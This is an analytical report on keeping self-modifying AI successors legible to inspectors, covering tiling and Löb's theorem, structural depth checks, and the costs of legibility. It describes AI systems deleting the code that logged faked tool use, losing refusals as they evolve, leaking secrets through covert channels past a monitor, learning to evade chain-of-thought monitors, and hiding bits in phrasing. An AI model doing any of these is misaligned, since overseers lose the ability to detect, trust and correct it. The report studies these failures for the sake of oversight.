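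The program admitted a new agent to the archive only if it ran and could still edit code, so every surviving generation kept that ability. The program did not check for legibility. Zhang and colleagues reported no harmful behaviour, but warned that repeated self-modification could produce "increasingly complex and uninterpretable internal logic". In this system, people could at least read the changes, which were ordinary edits to Python code.

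In a side experiment, an agent removed the means of checking on it. When the context grew very long, the agent's language model sometimes faked tool use by writing out a command and a plausible result, such as a list of passed tests, without running anything. To detect this, the researchers had the software insert special markers whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating tool use. The researchers then ran 150 rounds in which agents scored up to 2 points for avoiding such fakery on three tasks. One agent reached 1.67 honestly. Another reached 2.0 after only two modifications by deleting the code that logged the markers, despite instructions not to change it. The model kept faking tool use, but it no longer had markers to copy, so the faking went undetected.

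This result bears more directly on legibility than the others, because the markers were meant to show outsiders what the agent had really done. The edit also looked like routine cleanup. Its code comment described a switch to a "structured format instead of text markers", which a busy reviewer might well approve. This is one agent in one run, and it does not show that the agent meant to deceive anyone, but the motive hardly matters for B. The scoring rewarded the absence of detected faults, so it favoured an agent that had disabled the detector, and all that agent's descendants would start without the markers.

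In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked more systematically for the loss of safeguards in agents that change their model, memory, tools or workflow. In the memory test, a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through software problems for three rounds and drew strategies from its attempts. Before this, it had refused 99.4 per cent of harmful coding requests. With the strategies in its context, it refused 54.4 per cent, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. The model's weights did not change. Part of the fall in refusals may come from the extra text in the context, whatever it contained.

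The workflow test is more troubling for an inspector. An automated search spent 20 rounds improving how an agent organised its coding work, and the agent's refusal rate fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. Yet the winning workflow looked harmless. It made three independent attempts and combined them into one answer. Shao and colleagues traced the drop to the combining step, which tended to favour the most detailed attempt, often the most dangerous one when the request was harmful. Anyone could read this design in full and still miss what it would do, so readable code does not guarantee the kind of legibility a treaty would need.

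Models that trained themselves also gradually became less safe, even when the data they generated contained nothing overtly harmful. Memory could fail more suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job lasting 100 rounds, an agent's behaviour stayed steady until about round 60 and then collapsed. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it seems to have concluded that refunds earn good ratings. Inspectors at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. In a test of tool reuse, the team gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks in which a tool made for the harmless first task could be dangerous in the second. On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases.

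Repairs only partly restored the agents' safety. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original 99.4. A round of safety training after self-training raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5 to only 62.75 per cent. Roesner and Kohno (2026) likewise found in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that flaws acquired during self-modification often persist through later generations, even when those generations evolve on clean tests.

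Refusing harmful requests and being legible are different properties, and a system can lose either one without the other. These experiments also used small research systems, many of them built on models now well out of date, and followed them over fairly short runs. But the same mechanism probably applies to legibility. The agents' safeguards weakened without anyone asking for it, because the process rewarded performance and did not check the safeguards. Legibility is at least as vulnerable, because keeping a system legible may directly reduce its performance, whereas refusing harmful requests does not lower an agent's score on an ordinary software benchmark.

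Gong and colleagues cite one result that concerns legibility. Repeated feedback on their tasks led agents with fixed weights to develop covert ways of communicating, and the agents leaked confidential information despite explicit restrictions and a monitor that read their messages. Gong and colleagues caution that finding the same failure in several descendants does not prove that one generation passed it to the next, because the same cause may have affected each of them separately. Researchers have to trace where each component came from and test the descendants independently to establish inheritance.

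Some evidence also indicates that safeguards last when the selection process checks for them. Pu and colleagues describe a method called ReSI, which in each round promotes the candidate with the largest gain in safety among those that remain helpful enough and follow instructions well enough. Four models went through between one and three accepted rounds. That is a small number of rounds, but it suggests that the losses in the other experiments came from what the scores left out rather than from self-modification itself. Zhang and colleagues similarly propose that a system like theirs could modify itself to be more transparent if transparency were part of the score.

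Such a score would have to stay out of the builder's reach. Pu and colleagues report an experiment in which an evaluator and the skills it judged evolved together. When the researchers removed the evaluator's fixed reference points, one of its measures passed almost everything. Zhang and colleagues hid their checking functions from agents after finding that agents gamed the score more often when they could see the functions. Hiding the grading code from A1 would be harder, because a system that writes most of a company's code is likely to have seen the code that grades its successors.

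## Can one generation prove that the next will be inspectable?

Self-modifying agents can't game a valid proof the way they can game a legibility score, but a proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. If A1 could prove that A2 will be legible, and A2 could prove the same of A3, State B would depend much less on tests that a later system might learn to beat. Researchers have found that it is very hard for a system to prove that a successor's reasoning is trustworthy. Some facts about a successor's design are much easier to prove, and a few of them would help an inspector.

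### Approving a successor without predicting it

The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not know which moves it would play. In *Vingean reflection*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that they had good reason to run it anyway. They knew how it searched through possible games, so they could conclude that its search was aimed at winning and would be effective.

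Yudkowsky calls this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. It is reasoning about a mind, often one much like your own, whose exact outputs you can't predict. *New report* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that led this work, explains that an agent can't predict its smarter successor's actions in detail, because an agent that could would already be as smart as the successor.

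Like Deep Blue's programmers, who couldn't check every possible move in advance, A1 can't check that inspectors could follow every sentence A2 will ever write. It has to use facts about how A2 works to prove something general, such as "inspectors will be able to follow whatever A2 does". MIRI's researchers studied this problem using imaginary agents that act only on formal proofs. They thought real systems were unlikely to work that way, but had no better formal model of an agent reasoning about its successor in general terms.

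### Löb's theorem and the tiling problem

A proof system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. Call one such system T, and write □P for "T contains a proof of P". It seems harmless for T to include the principle that whatever it proves is true, or □P → P. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that T can prove this principle only for statements it can prove anyway:

if T proves (□P → P), then T proves P.

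The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself and is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P", or L ↔ (□L → P). Suppose T proves L. Then T proves "if T proves L, then P". T also proves that it proves L, so it proves P. By the assumption □P → P, P is true. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then P". That statement is equivalent to L, so T proves L and, by the earlier steps, P.

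A system that proves "if I prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" also proves 0 = 1, and the same holds for any other falsehood. So no sound system can prove that everything it proves is true. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) cites the logician Raymond Smullyan's term "modest" for reasoners that are confident in the particular beliefs they have proofs for, but not in their beliefs in general.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013) why this matters for successors. A design "tiles" if agents that have it would build successors that have it too, as one tile repeats across a floor. Suppose A1 takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action is safe, where "safe" means that inspectors can still follow the line of systems. A1 wants to build A2, which follows the same rule and uses the same T but finds proofs that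 A1 would never think of. Building A2 is itself an action, so A1 needs a proof that it is safe. The natural argument has three steps:

1. A2 takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, it is safe.
3. Therefore every action A2 takes is safe.

A1 can establish step 1 by reading A2's code. Step 2 is the principle that Löb's theorem restricts, and A1 needs it for every action A2 might consider, including "switch to a notation that nobody else can read". T can prove step 2 for that action only if T also proves that the secret notation is safe. The notation isn't safe, so if T is sound, it can't prove this, and A1 can't complete the argument. A1 then has to reject A2, even though A2 follows the same rule as A1 and may be an exact copy of it.

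The obstacle doesn't mean that A2 would do anything wrong. A human mathematician who trusts T can accept all three steps and conclude that A2 is safe, but A1 can't reach this conclusion using only T.

### Ways around the obstacle, and what they leave open

The simplest repair gives A1 a stronger proof system than A2. If A1 uses T plus the axiom "whatever T proves is true", it can approve an A2 that uses T alone. But A2 then needs a successor with a still weaker system, so a line that starts with ten such axioms runs out after ten handovers. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, presents two ways to build an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. Abram Demski, who has worked on tiling for years, has lost interest in this approach.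 He writes in *Seeking collaborators* that probability seems to offer strong enough results with "much less suspicious-looking solutions".

Another repair changes what the agent believes about itself. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* models agents that have strong evidence for their beliefs but don't always know whether they know something. Löb's theorem doesn't follow in this logic, which removes the obstacle, but A1 would still need a reason to think that A2 will weigh evidence well.

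*Working through a small tiling result* changes what the agent has to prove. In its example, a program is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program as its successor. The program and every later one in the line should take the chocolate. If the program accepts a successor only when it can prove that the successor and all later programs will always do so, Löb's theorem prevents it from accepting a copy of itself.

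The repaired program defines a good successor differently. A program is good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that can be proved good in this same sense. The copy now passes easily, because it takes the chocolate and accepts a successor only after finding a proof that it is good. The program no longer has to show in advance that all later proofs will be correct, only that each later successor will come with one. An outsider who trusts the proof system can then conclude that every program in the line takes the chocolate, though the program itself can't. But the repair is brittle, because the program would reject a harmless successor that looked for a proof that a proof exists instead of the proof itself.

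The most active recent work uses probability instead of proof. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this. The agents it describes follow updateless decision theory, which means choosing the action you would have wanted to commit to before learning your situation. Such an agent should have little reason to rewrite its later self, which will already do what the agent would have committed to.

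In their main theorem, the agent knows that its later choices will come from the same decision procedure, but not what those choices will be. Under strong assumptions, it never strictly prefers to modify itself. One is that each modification can change the agent's response to only one situation. Another is that the agent values its best future choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew what that choice was. Demski and colleagues compare this second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle".

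The theorem has two further gaps when applied to legibility. First, an agent that never strictly prefers to change itself may still be indifferent, and an indifferent A1 could build an opaque A2. Second, the theorem assumes that the world is "fair", meaning that it rewards or punishes an agent for what it does and not for how it thinks. A legibility agreement deliberately breaks this assumption, because State B will treat two versions of A2 differently if only one is readable, even if they would behave identically. That may give A1 a good reason to choose the readable version, but the theorem can't show that A1 will do so.

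Demski and colleagues also want to account for agents with limited time to think. They start from logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted, while avoiding inconsistencies that are easy to exploit. As it runs, a logical inductor comes to predict that its future probabilities will agree with its present ones, which is a form of the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out for proof systems. But this holds only in the long run, and its early probabilities can be almost anything. Demski describes the existing tiling result for agents based on logical induction as limited. It covers only a fixed number of steps ahead, and only alternatives simple enough for the agent to work out in advance.

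Progress since then has been slow. A second paper, *Communication & Trust*, drops the assumption that self-modifications are a separate class of actions whose effects are certain. It assumes, more realistically, that every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, but Demski's *Understanding Trust project update* calls the paper an incremental improvement. In *Coherent care*, he writes that he has found it difficult to settle on an achievable next step. One question he has proposed for 2026 is closer to State B's problem, but negotiators can't plan on having an answer. According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, a mentor page from a research training programme, he asks when a logical inductor representing human scientific and philosophical progress should trust another representing AI progress.

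### Gödel machines and changes that carry proofs

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), published ten years before the paper on tiling agents, describes a machine that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was worthwhile. Its starting code has two parts, one that works on the machine's task and one that searches for proofs. The proof searcher has axioms describing the hardware, the starting code, what the designers know about the environment, and a utility function that measures success. It looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now would bring higher utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds both, the machine switches to the new program, which may replace the proof searcher too.

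The design is more than a greedy search because it compares each rewrite with leaving the code alone. An unchanged machine would go on looking for better rewrites, so the proof has to show that switching now beats waiting for any of them. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms and the machine's resources. He also accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove useful, however good it is. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* notes that Löb's theorem causes trouble for self-rewriting machines in general. Ideally, a machine would prove before a rewrite that its new version will reason correctly, but it can't prove even that its present version does.

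A Gödel machine also gives no weight to legibility unless its utility function includes it. If the machine could prove that faster but unreadable code would increase its expected utility, it would switch to that code, and the proof would be valid.

Practical systems have dropped the proofs. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that they instead run the modified code and see how well it does, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did when it chose agents by their coding scores. Such scores can be a poor guide to later generations. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues report a mismatch between a coding agent's benchmark performance and its potential for further self-improvement.

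Amin (2026) argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that proofs are becoming practical again because language models can now write them and small programs, such as the core of the proof checker Lean, can verify them. In her scheme, a person, a search procedure or a language model proposes a change to a system and supplies evidence, such as a proof, that the change meets a stated policy. A gate checks the evidence and admits or refuses the change. Only the gate needs to be trustworthy, and it can be small because checking a proof is far easier than finding one.

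Her worked example is an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) that can change its own rules while running. The policy lets a change add new behaviour but not alter existing behaviour. One proposal defines expressions that begin with a number, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. Existing expressions keep their results, with (+ 1 2) still giving 3, so the proof succeeds and the gate accepts the change. Another would double every numerical result. No proof can show that this preserves existing behaviour, so the gate rejects it.

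This is a long way from a frontier AI system. An interpreter follows exact rules, so people can prove theorems about it, whereas nobody has written down what each of a neural network's weights should do. But the division of labour suits a legibility agreement, because State B can check A1's proof without trusting A1.

### Checking a design from outside

For some properties, inspectors may not need a proof from A1. A structural property is a fact about how a system's parts fit together, such as how many layers it has, whether it can loop, or what format it uses for memories, while a behavioural property is a fact about what the system does when it runs. A structural property that matters especially to inspectors is opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation a system can perform without passing through a step people can read.

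Suppose A and B agree on a limit of 200 steps and write a program, the checker, that reads a design and measures its longest unreadable chain. For simplicity, each layer counts as one step. A1 has 100 layers and writes a piece of text after each pass through them, so its longest chain is 100 steps and the checker accepts it. A1 then designs an A2 that runs the same layers eight times before writing anything. This A2's longest chain is 800 steps, so the checker rejects it.

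The argument for this approach is that it never runs into Löb's theorem. State B has to believe only that any design the checker passes has no unreadable chain longer than 200 steps. That is a theorem about a short program that people wrote, and they can prove it once, in ordinary mathematics, for all the designs the checker accepts. The theorem doesn't refer to anything A2 believes or proves, whereas step 2 of the tiling argument required A1 to vouch for all of A2's future reasoning. The check also satisfies Vinge's restriction, since no one has to predict what A2 will compute. The 200-step limit covers everything A2 could compute, because being more intelligent doesn't give a network extra layers.

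The argument holds only while the checker stays outside the line of systems it checks. If A2 could revise the checker, State B would again have to trust A2's reasoning. Amin's scheme lets the gate's policy change if another gate one level up approves. A treaty version would need a top gate that only States A and B together can alter. The checker also has to reject any design it can't analyse. If A1 invented a new kind of architecture, people would have to extend the checker and prove the theorem again before State A could use A2, and State A would resent the delay. The design that inspectors check must include any helper programs A2 calls, and it must match what is running on State A's machines.

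Inspectors run the checker on A2, and later on A3. Nobody proves at the start that all of A1's descendants will pass. Like the repaired chocolate program, the arrangement relies on a check being available for each new successor. If State A stops submitting designs, the guarantee covers only the systems that inspectors have already checked.

### What a structural check can't establish

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem applies to whether a program ever misleads an inspector, but not to how many layers it has, because two programs with different numbers of layers can behave identically.

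Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, show how a successor could defeat a gate that tries to judge behaviour. Their result concerns whether an update is an improvement, but the same construction works for behaviour that inspectors care about. A2 could contain a copy of the inspectors' gate, run it on itself, and then mislead the inspectors if the gate approves it or be honest if the gate rejects it, so either verdict would be wrong. Even a gate that makes random choices can't keep its chance of error to a third or less on every program. The construction fails against the depth check, because A2 can change its behaviour in response to a verdict but can't change how many layers the checker has already counted.

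Inspectors could tolerate this result. It rules out a gate that approves every good successor and rejects every bad one, but it still allows a gate that approves only successors with a proof. Such a gate would reject some good designs, which adds to the legibility tax.

The theorems also concern programs that can run forever. A network that reads exactly 1,000 pieces of text, from a vocabulary of 100,000, has a finite number of possible inputs, but that number is 10^5000, far too many for any computer to test. Moser and colleagues show that guarantees become possible again if the gate runs tests of limited length on a limited number of candidates, but only for the score those tests measure. They construct a chain of updates in which that score rises with every update while the true score falls. If inspections lasted 1,000 steps, for example, each generation might write more clearly than the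 last for the first 1,000 steps and less clearly after that.

Proving that A2's text means what it says is harder still. A depth limit forces long reasoning through text, but the words need not carry their ordinary meanings. Suppose A2 can phrase each sentence in eight equally natural ways. Each choice of phrasing can carry three bits, so 100 fluent sentences could hide 300 bits, enough for a message of about 37 characters. A program that counts layers can't detect this. A1 couldn't supply a proof that the text has its ordinary meaning either, because a gate like Amin's needs its policy in a formal language, and there is no agreed formal definition of that property.

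Evidence about meaning will therefore have to be statistical. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical certificates and limits the total probability of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement. Inspectors could do the same for legibility by allowing a smaller probability of error at each successive handover. If the limit across all handovers were 5 per cent, they could allow 2.5 per cent at the first, 1.25 per cent at the second, and so on, down to about 0.005 per cent at the tenth. The test for accepting changes also has to keep admitting useful ones, and *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) proves that in some settings no test can do this while keeping the total risk bounded.

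The extra testing need not be extensive. If an opaque successor had a 50% chance of passing each test, six tests would be enough at the first handover and fifteen at the tenth. But this calculation assumes the tests are independent, and an opaque A2 that can detect when inspectors are testing it could pass all of them.

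## Why might more capable designs be harder to inspect?

Opaque designs may outperform legible ones because a network can pass only limited information to itself in words, and researchers have found several ways to bypass them. So far, the measured gains are modest and come mostly from small models. Keeping a system legible has required anywhere from almost nothing extra to a thousandfold increase in computing, depending on how much of the system people want to understand.

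### Why standard transformers write their reasoning down

Korbak and colleagues compare the chain of thought to working memory, where a person holds one result while working on the next. A standard transformer can pass results from later layers back to earlier ones only as text, so A1, with its 100 layers, can carry out at most 100 dependent steps before it has to write something. Each token (a fragment of text) that it writes and reads back allows another 100 steps, so a thousand tokens of reasoning allow up to 100,000.

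As models improve, they need to write out their reasoning for fewer tasks, because they can do more within a single forward pass. An architecture that can send results back to earlier layers without putting them into words removes that need altogether.

Whether people can follow a model's written reasoning depends on how the model was trained. If developers reward only correct answers, the reasoning can drift from plain English. Developers may also reward or penalise the reasoning itself. Even if they score only the answers, training a model to give answers that please people can change its written reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

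### Ways to reason without words

A token drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information. The network's hidden state at the top layer is a list of numbers that might contain 4,096 entries of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits. That is nearly 4,000 times as much, though the network won't use all of it. A standard transformer picks a token and discards the top-layer state. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model must then either use tokens to describe its intermediate results or work them out again.

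*The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes a method called Coconut, in which the model feeds its hidden state straight back in as the next input instead of writing out its reasoning. Each such state is called a continuous thought. A run of these replaces the same number of written tokens, and only the final answer comes out as text. One continuous thought can in principle hold several possible next steps at once, whereas written reasoning has to commit to one. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) attributes both the efficiency and the safety concern to continuous thoughts having "no inherent textual interpretation".

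The full-bandwidth transformer adds a second channel alongside the words. At each step, it combines the token it has just written with the top-layer hidden state and feeds both back in, which adds less than 1 per cent to the computing per token. Wang and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters. After instruction tuning, their best model scored 73.1 per cent on a test of grade-school mathematics, against 68.4 for a standard model trained on the same 400 billion tokens and 70.1 for one trained on a trillion. On a coding test, the trillion-token model scored higher, 50.0 to 48.8. The new model needed about one and a half times the usual computing per training token, so its advantage for a given amount of computing is smaller than these scores suggest.

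The full-bandwidth model still writes fluent text, so inspectors who checked only that A2 writes out its reasoning would miss how it differs from a standard model. Over a thousand tokens, a 100-layer model of either kind can carry out 100,000 dependent steps. The standard model has to pass its results through a written token every 100 steps, while the full-bandwidth model can carry them through all 100,000 without writing them down. This raises the opaque serial depth from 100 to 100,000, which a depth checker would detect.

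State B would also learn less from a transcript about what the model had computed. Anyone who has a standard model's weights and the text can rerun the computation in one pass, but one ordinary pass through the full-bandwidth model gives the wrong internal states. Wang and colleagues found that three passes recovered the correct states to within about 1.2 per cent on four sample solutions. Inspectors with the weights could therefore approximate the states closely, but they would still have to interpret them.

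Recurrent depth is another route, and it gave the rejected A2 its chain of 800 unreadable steps. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Huginn, a model that repeats a block of four layers. Huginn's score on a test of everyday common sense rose from 58.5 per cent with 8 loops to 64.7 with 16, but only to 65.2 with 32. Its speed fell from 726 tokens a second to 201. Changing the number of loops did not require retraining, so for a model of this kind, inspectors would have to check a setting on the running machine as well as the weights.

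Looping doesn't always improve performance. In one comparison in the survey, a model that ran 12 layers twice scored 34.3 on mathematics problems, while a model with 24 separate layers scored 29.3 after the same amount of training data. But the looped model was worse at predicting ordinary text. A model that ran 8 layers three times scored 0.9 points below the 24-layer model on mathematics, and one that ran 4 layers six times scored 4.5 points below it. Looping makes a model harder to inspect only if developers use it to add depth, and these looped models have no more unwritten depth than the standard one because they all run 24 layers per token.

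Other recent results also differ. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes controlled comparisons in standard pretraining as "more mixed" than the results on reasoning tasks, and cites a finding that looped models are much worse at memorisation. In contrast, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Loop the Loopies!* that their looped models consistently beat standard transformers given the same pretraining compute. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) finds that looping can match an unlooped model with half the total parameters, which saves memory more than compute. These gains are useful, but small enough that a developer could forgo them and stay competitive.

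Teams of agents could also communicate without words. Two copies of A1 represent information internally in the same way, so one could take the other's hidden states as input instead of reading a message. Agents built on different models would first have to learn to translate between their hidden states, which gives text an advantage when systems from several developers work together. This argument is based on how the networks work, not on experiments.

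### How training changes the text

A system that still reasons in text may write less of it, because every token takes time and money. Korbak and colleagues warn that a penalty on length could lead a model to skip important steps. The OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitorability, or how well an overseer can detect or predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning and actions, tends to rise with the length of the reasoning.

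The length of a model's reasoning may not determine how easy it is to monitor, though. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that made models easier to monitor on safety tests while shortening their reasoning. Rewarding length alone brought no improvement on those tests, and in another setting it produced long, repetitive text. The method seems to work by making the reasoning a more accurate account of what the model goes on to do. Short reasoning can therefore be informative if developers train for that.

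*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that training on hard problems improves monitorability much less than training on easy or medium ones. Its tests of training length used a base model with only 1.5 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for frontier systems. If it does, that is a problem for inspectors, because developers train models on hard problems to make them more capable.

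Rewarding reasoning that looks good is riskier than rewarding short reasoning. Suppose a monitor reads A1's reasoning during training and deducts points whenever it finds a plan to cheat. A1 can avoid the deduction by giving up the plan or by leaving it out of the text. If it cheats without writing down the plan, it also keeps any points the cheating earns, so training may favour concealment over honesty.

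*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) describes experiments in which Emmons and colleagues gave models increasing help in evading a monitor. Prompts with a specific plan for hiding the reasoning sometimes worked. With enough reinforcement learning against the monitor, the models evaded it completely. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* describes a company that applied a related kind of pressure in practice, training its model's reasoning heavily against a reward model, a second network that scores text.

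Current models may be poor at concealment unless they are trained in it. OpenAI found that the models it tested struggled to control their chains of thought when asked to. Larger models were somewhat better at this, but control declined with more post-training and with longer thinking.

Developers can create the same pressure without scoring the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues note that if a company reads the reasoning to find cheating and then fixes the loopholes it finds, it may select, over many training runs, for models whose cheating doesn't appear in the text. They also decline to recommend showing reasoning to users, because publicity could push developers into training it to "look safe". A legibility agreement would expose A1's reasoning to a hostile government, which could apply much more pressure than users can. Inspections could therefore make A2 less legible, by tempting State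 A to train it to avoid whatever B's inspectors had objected to in A1.

### What legibility has cost

OpenAI researchers made the first measurements of a legibility tax. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on grade-school mathematics and rewarded only correct answers. The model became accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, given 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at judging whether the solutions were correct.

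The team then trained a "prover" against a much smaller "verifier", which had to predict whether each solution was correct. In its helpful role, the prover earned points for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its sneaky role, it earned points for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. After several rounds, the helpful solutions were as easy for people to check as those of the model before training, and considerably more accurate. They were less accurate than those of the model rewarded only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracy of the helpful solutions at 60 per cent and that of the correctness-only model at 80 per cent.

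Training worked when the verifier was between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size. It became unstable when the verifier was ten thousand times smaller than the prover, though Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poor settings as the cause. If the result generalises, B's inspecting system can be much weaker than A2, but there is a limit to how much weaker.

Kim and Lee nearly eliminated the loss of accuracy that comes from training a model to make its solutions checkable. They used one model to solve each problem and a second to rewrite the solution so that a small verifier could check it. The first model got 57.0 per cent of problems right and the rewritten solutions were right 56.9 per cent of the time, while a single model trained to do both jobs got 22.3 per cent. The experiment used a fairly old model with 7 billion parameters, and Kim and Lee did not test whether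 people found the rewritten solutions easier to follow.

State B most needs to know why A2 makes its proposals, and a translator doesn't explain that. In this line of research, a solution is legible if a reader can check it, regardless of how the model arrived at it. That is valuable in mathematics, where a proof's correctness doesn't depend on what its author was thinking. But if A2 proposed a change to a shared electricity network and supplied a clear proof that the change was safe, State B's inspectors could check the proof and still not know why A2 proposed it.

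Researchers have given up far more to make a model's workings easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models in which almost all the weights are zero (about 999 in every 1,000 in the sparsest), so that each unit connects to only a few others. For a set of simple programming tasks, the part of the network that performed the task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model of similar ability. The part that closes quoted text with the matching quotation mark had 12 components and 9 connections.

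That level of detail let the researchers predict mistakes. One model estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal over all the text so far, so they expected a very long list to dilute the signal and cause an error. It did, and the same method also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. An inspector who understood A2 this well could predict its behavior in situations nobody had tested.

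But these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of comparable ability, and the team thinks they are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. A year later, Barez and colleagues still call it challenging to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. If the legible design needs that much more computing, no penalty that rivals could plausibly impose would make State A choose it.

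The company Guide Labs argues that a model can be made legible with few extra parameters and little loss of performance. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) add a module between a model's last layer and its output. The module divides each prediction into contributions from about 33,000 labelled concepts, from further unlabelled concepts, and from a remainder. It takes up about 4 per cent of the parameters in their 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, and they estimate it would take up less than 1 per cent at frontier scale. In training runs spanning a thousandfold range of computing, the module lowered performance by a small, fixed amount. Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing.

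The module adds little overhead partly because it explains so little of the computation. It sits after the last layer, so it can show which concepts contributed to a word but not how the layers below arrived at them. Its measure of how much the concepts explain also counts unlabelled concepts. A commenter in the forum discussion *Steerling-8B* objects that training the module to match labels could make a model look interpretable without the labelled concepts driving its decisions. The design partly addresses this objection because it adds each concept's contribution directly into the prediction. But a label could still misdescribe its concept, and A2 could plan an attack in its lower layers while the module correctly showed that A2's next word was about the weather.

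### Why text may stay competitive

A model that reasons in words can start by imitating the centuries of worked arguments in human text, while one that reasons in hidden states has to learn its own methods. Coconut, which reasons in hidden states, still depends on written reasoning to get started. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes how Coconut's training begins with written reasoning and replaces it with hidden states in stages.

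Agents that reason in text are also easier to debug. When one fails, engineers can read its reasoning to find out where it went wrong. Korbak and colleagues note that reasoning traces have exposed faulty tests, software bugs and answers that the model had memorised. A company that gave up readable reasoning would lose a tool it uses to improve its models, which would offset some of the gains from the change.

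Existing training methods also suit text. A standard transformer can train on every position in a document at once, because the words are already there. When hidden states are fed back in, each position depends on the one before, so the positions can't all be computed at once. Wang and colleagues got around this by approximating the feedback with a few parallel passes. When they trained with only one or two passes, the model became unstable once the feedback ran for longer, but using three passes in 3 per cent of the training batches fixed this. They have ideas for adapting reinforcement learning to their design but haven't tested them. A company with enough researchers, human or artificial, can probably overcome these obstacles.

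Trust is the advantage most likely to last. Schulz suggests that developers may hold back designs that are harder to make safe, either voluntarily or because governments require it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in a January 2026 issue brief that developers prefer architectures that need written reasoning until interpretability methods offer similar insight. Its example is turning down a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. The recommendation applies only "all else equal", a condition rarely met when developers are racing each other.

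If customers and regulators accept legible systems sooner, the developer earns money from them sooner, and that could outweigh a modest loss of capability. But State A doesn't need anyone's trust to run an opaque A2 inside its own laboratories, where A2 would design A3.

### When an AI does the searching

The reasons for keeping text are weaker if an AI system chooses the design. This claim rests on argument, because the experiments above tested particular designs and not an automated search among them. Human engineers favour systems they can debug by reading, so they tend to choose legible designs even when no rule requires it. A1, however, may be able to diagnose a fault from activations as easily as from words. In that case, a search run by A1 would favour legible designs only if somebody had included legibility in its objective.

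A1 can also try far more designs than people can, which increases the effect of any advantage that opacity brings. Suppose one in ten possible designs is opaque, and scores follow a bell curve, with opaque designs averaging one standard deviation higher than legible ones. Suppose the search then keeps the highest-scoring design.

| Designs tried | Chance that the best one is opaque |
|---|---|
| 10 | 34% |
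| 1,000 | 71% |
| 100,000 | 90% |

If opacity brought no advantage, the chance of choosing an opaque design would be 10 per cent in every row. Even though opaque designs are better on average, a team that tries ten designs will probably end up with a legible one, while a search through 100,000 will almost certainly end with an opaque one. These numbers are illustrative, and a real search would favour opaque designs less strongly. A1 would have to test most candidates as small models, and the mixed results on looping suggest that an advantage in one setting may disappear in another.

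The nearest experimental evidence comes from Kirchner and colleagues. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions became unreadable, although nobody had asked for that. When the reward also included a verifier's judgement, the solutions stayed readable but were somewhat less accurate. The experiment trained a single model rather than choosing between architectures, but an automated search likewise keeps whatever scores well.

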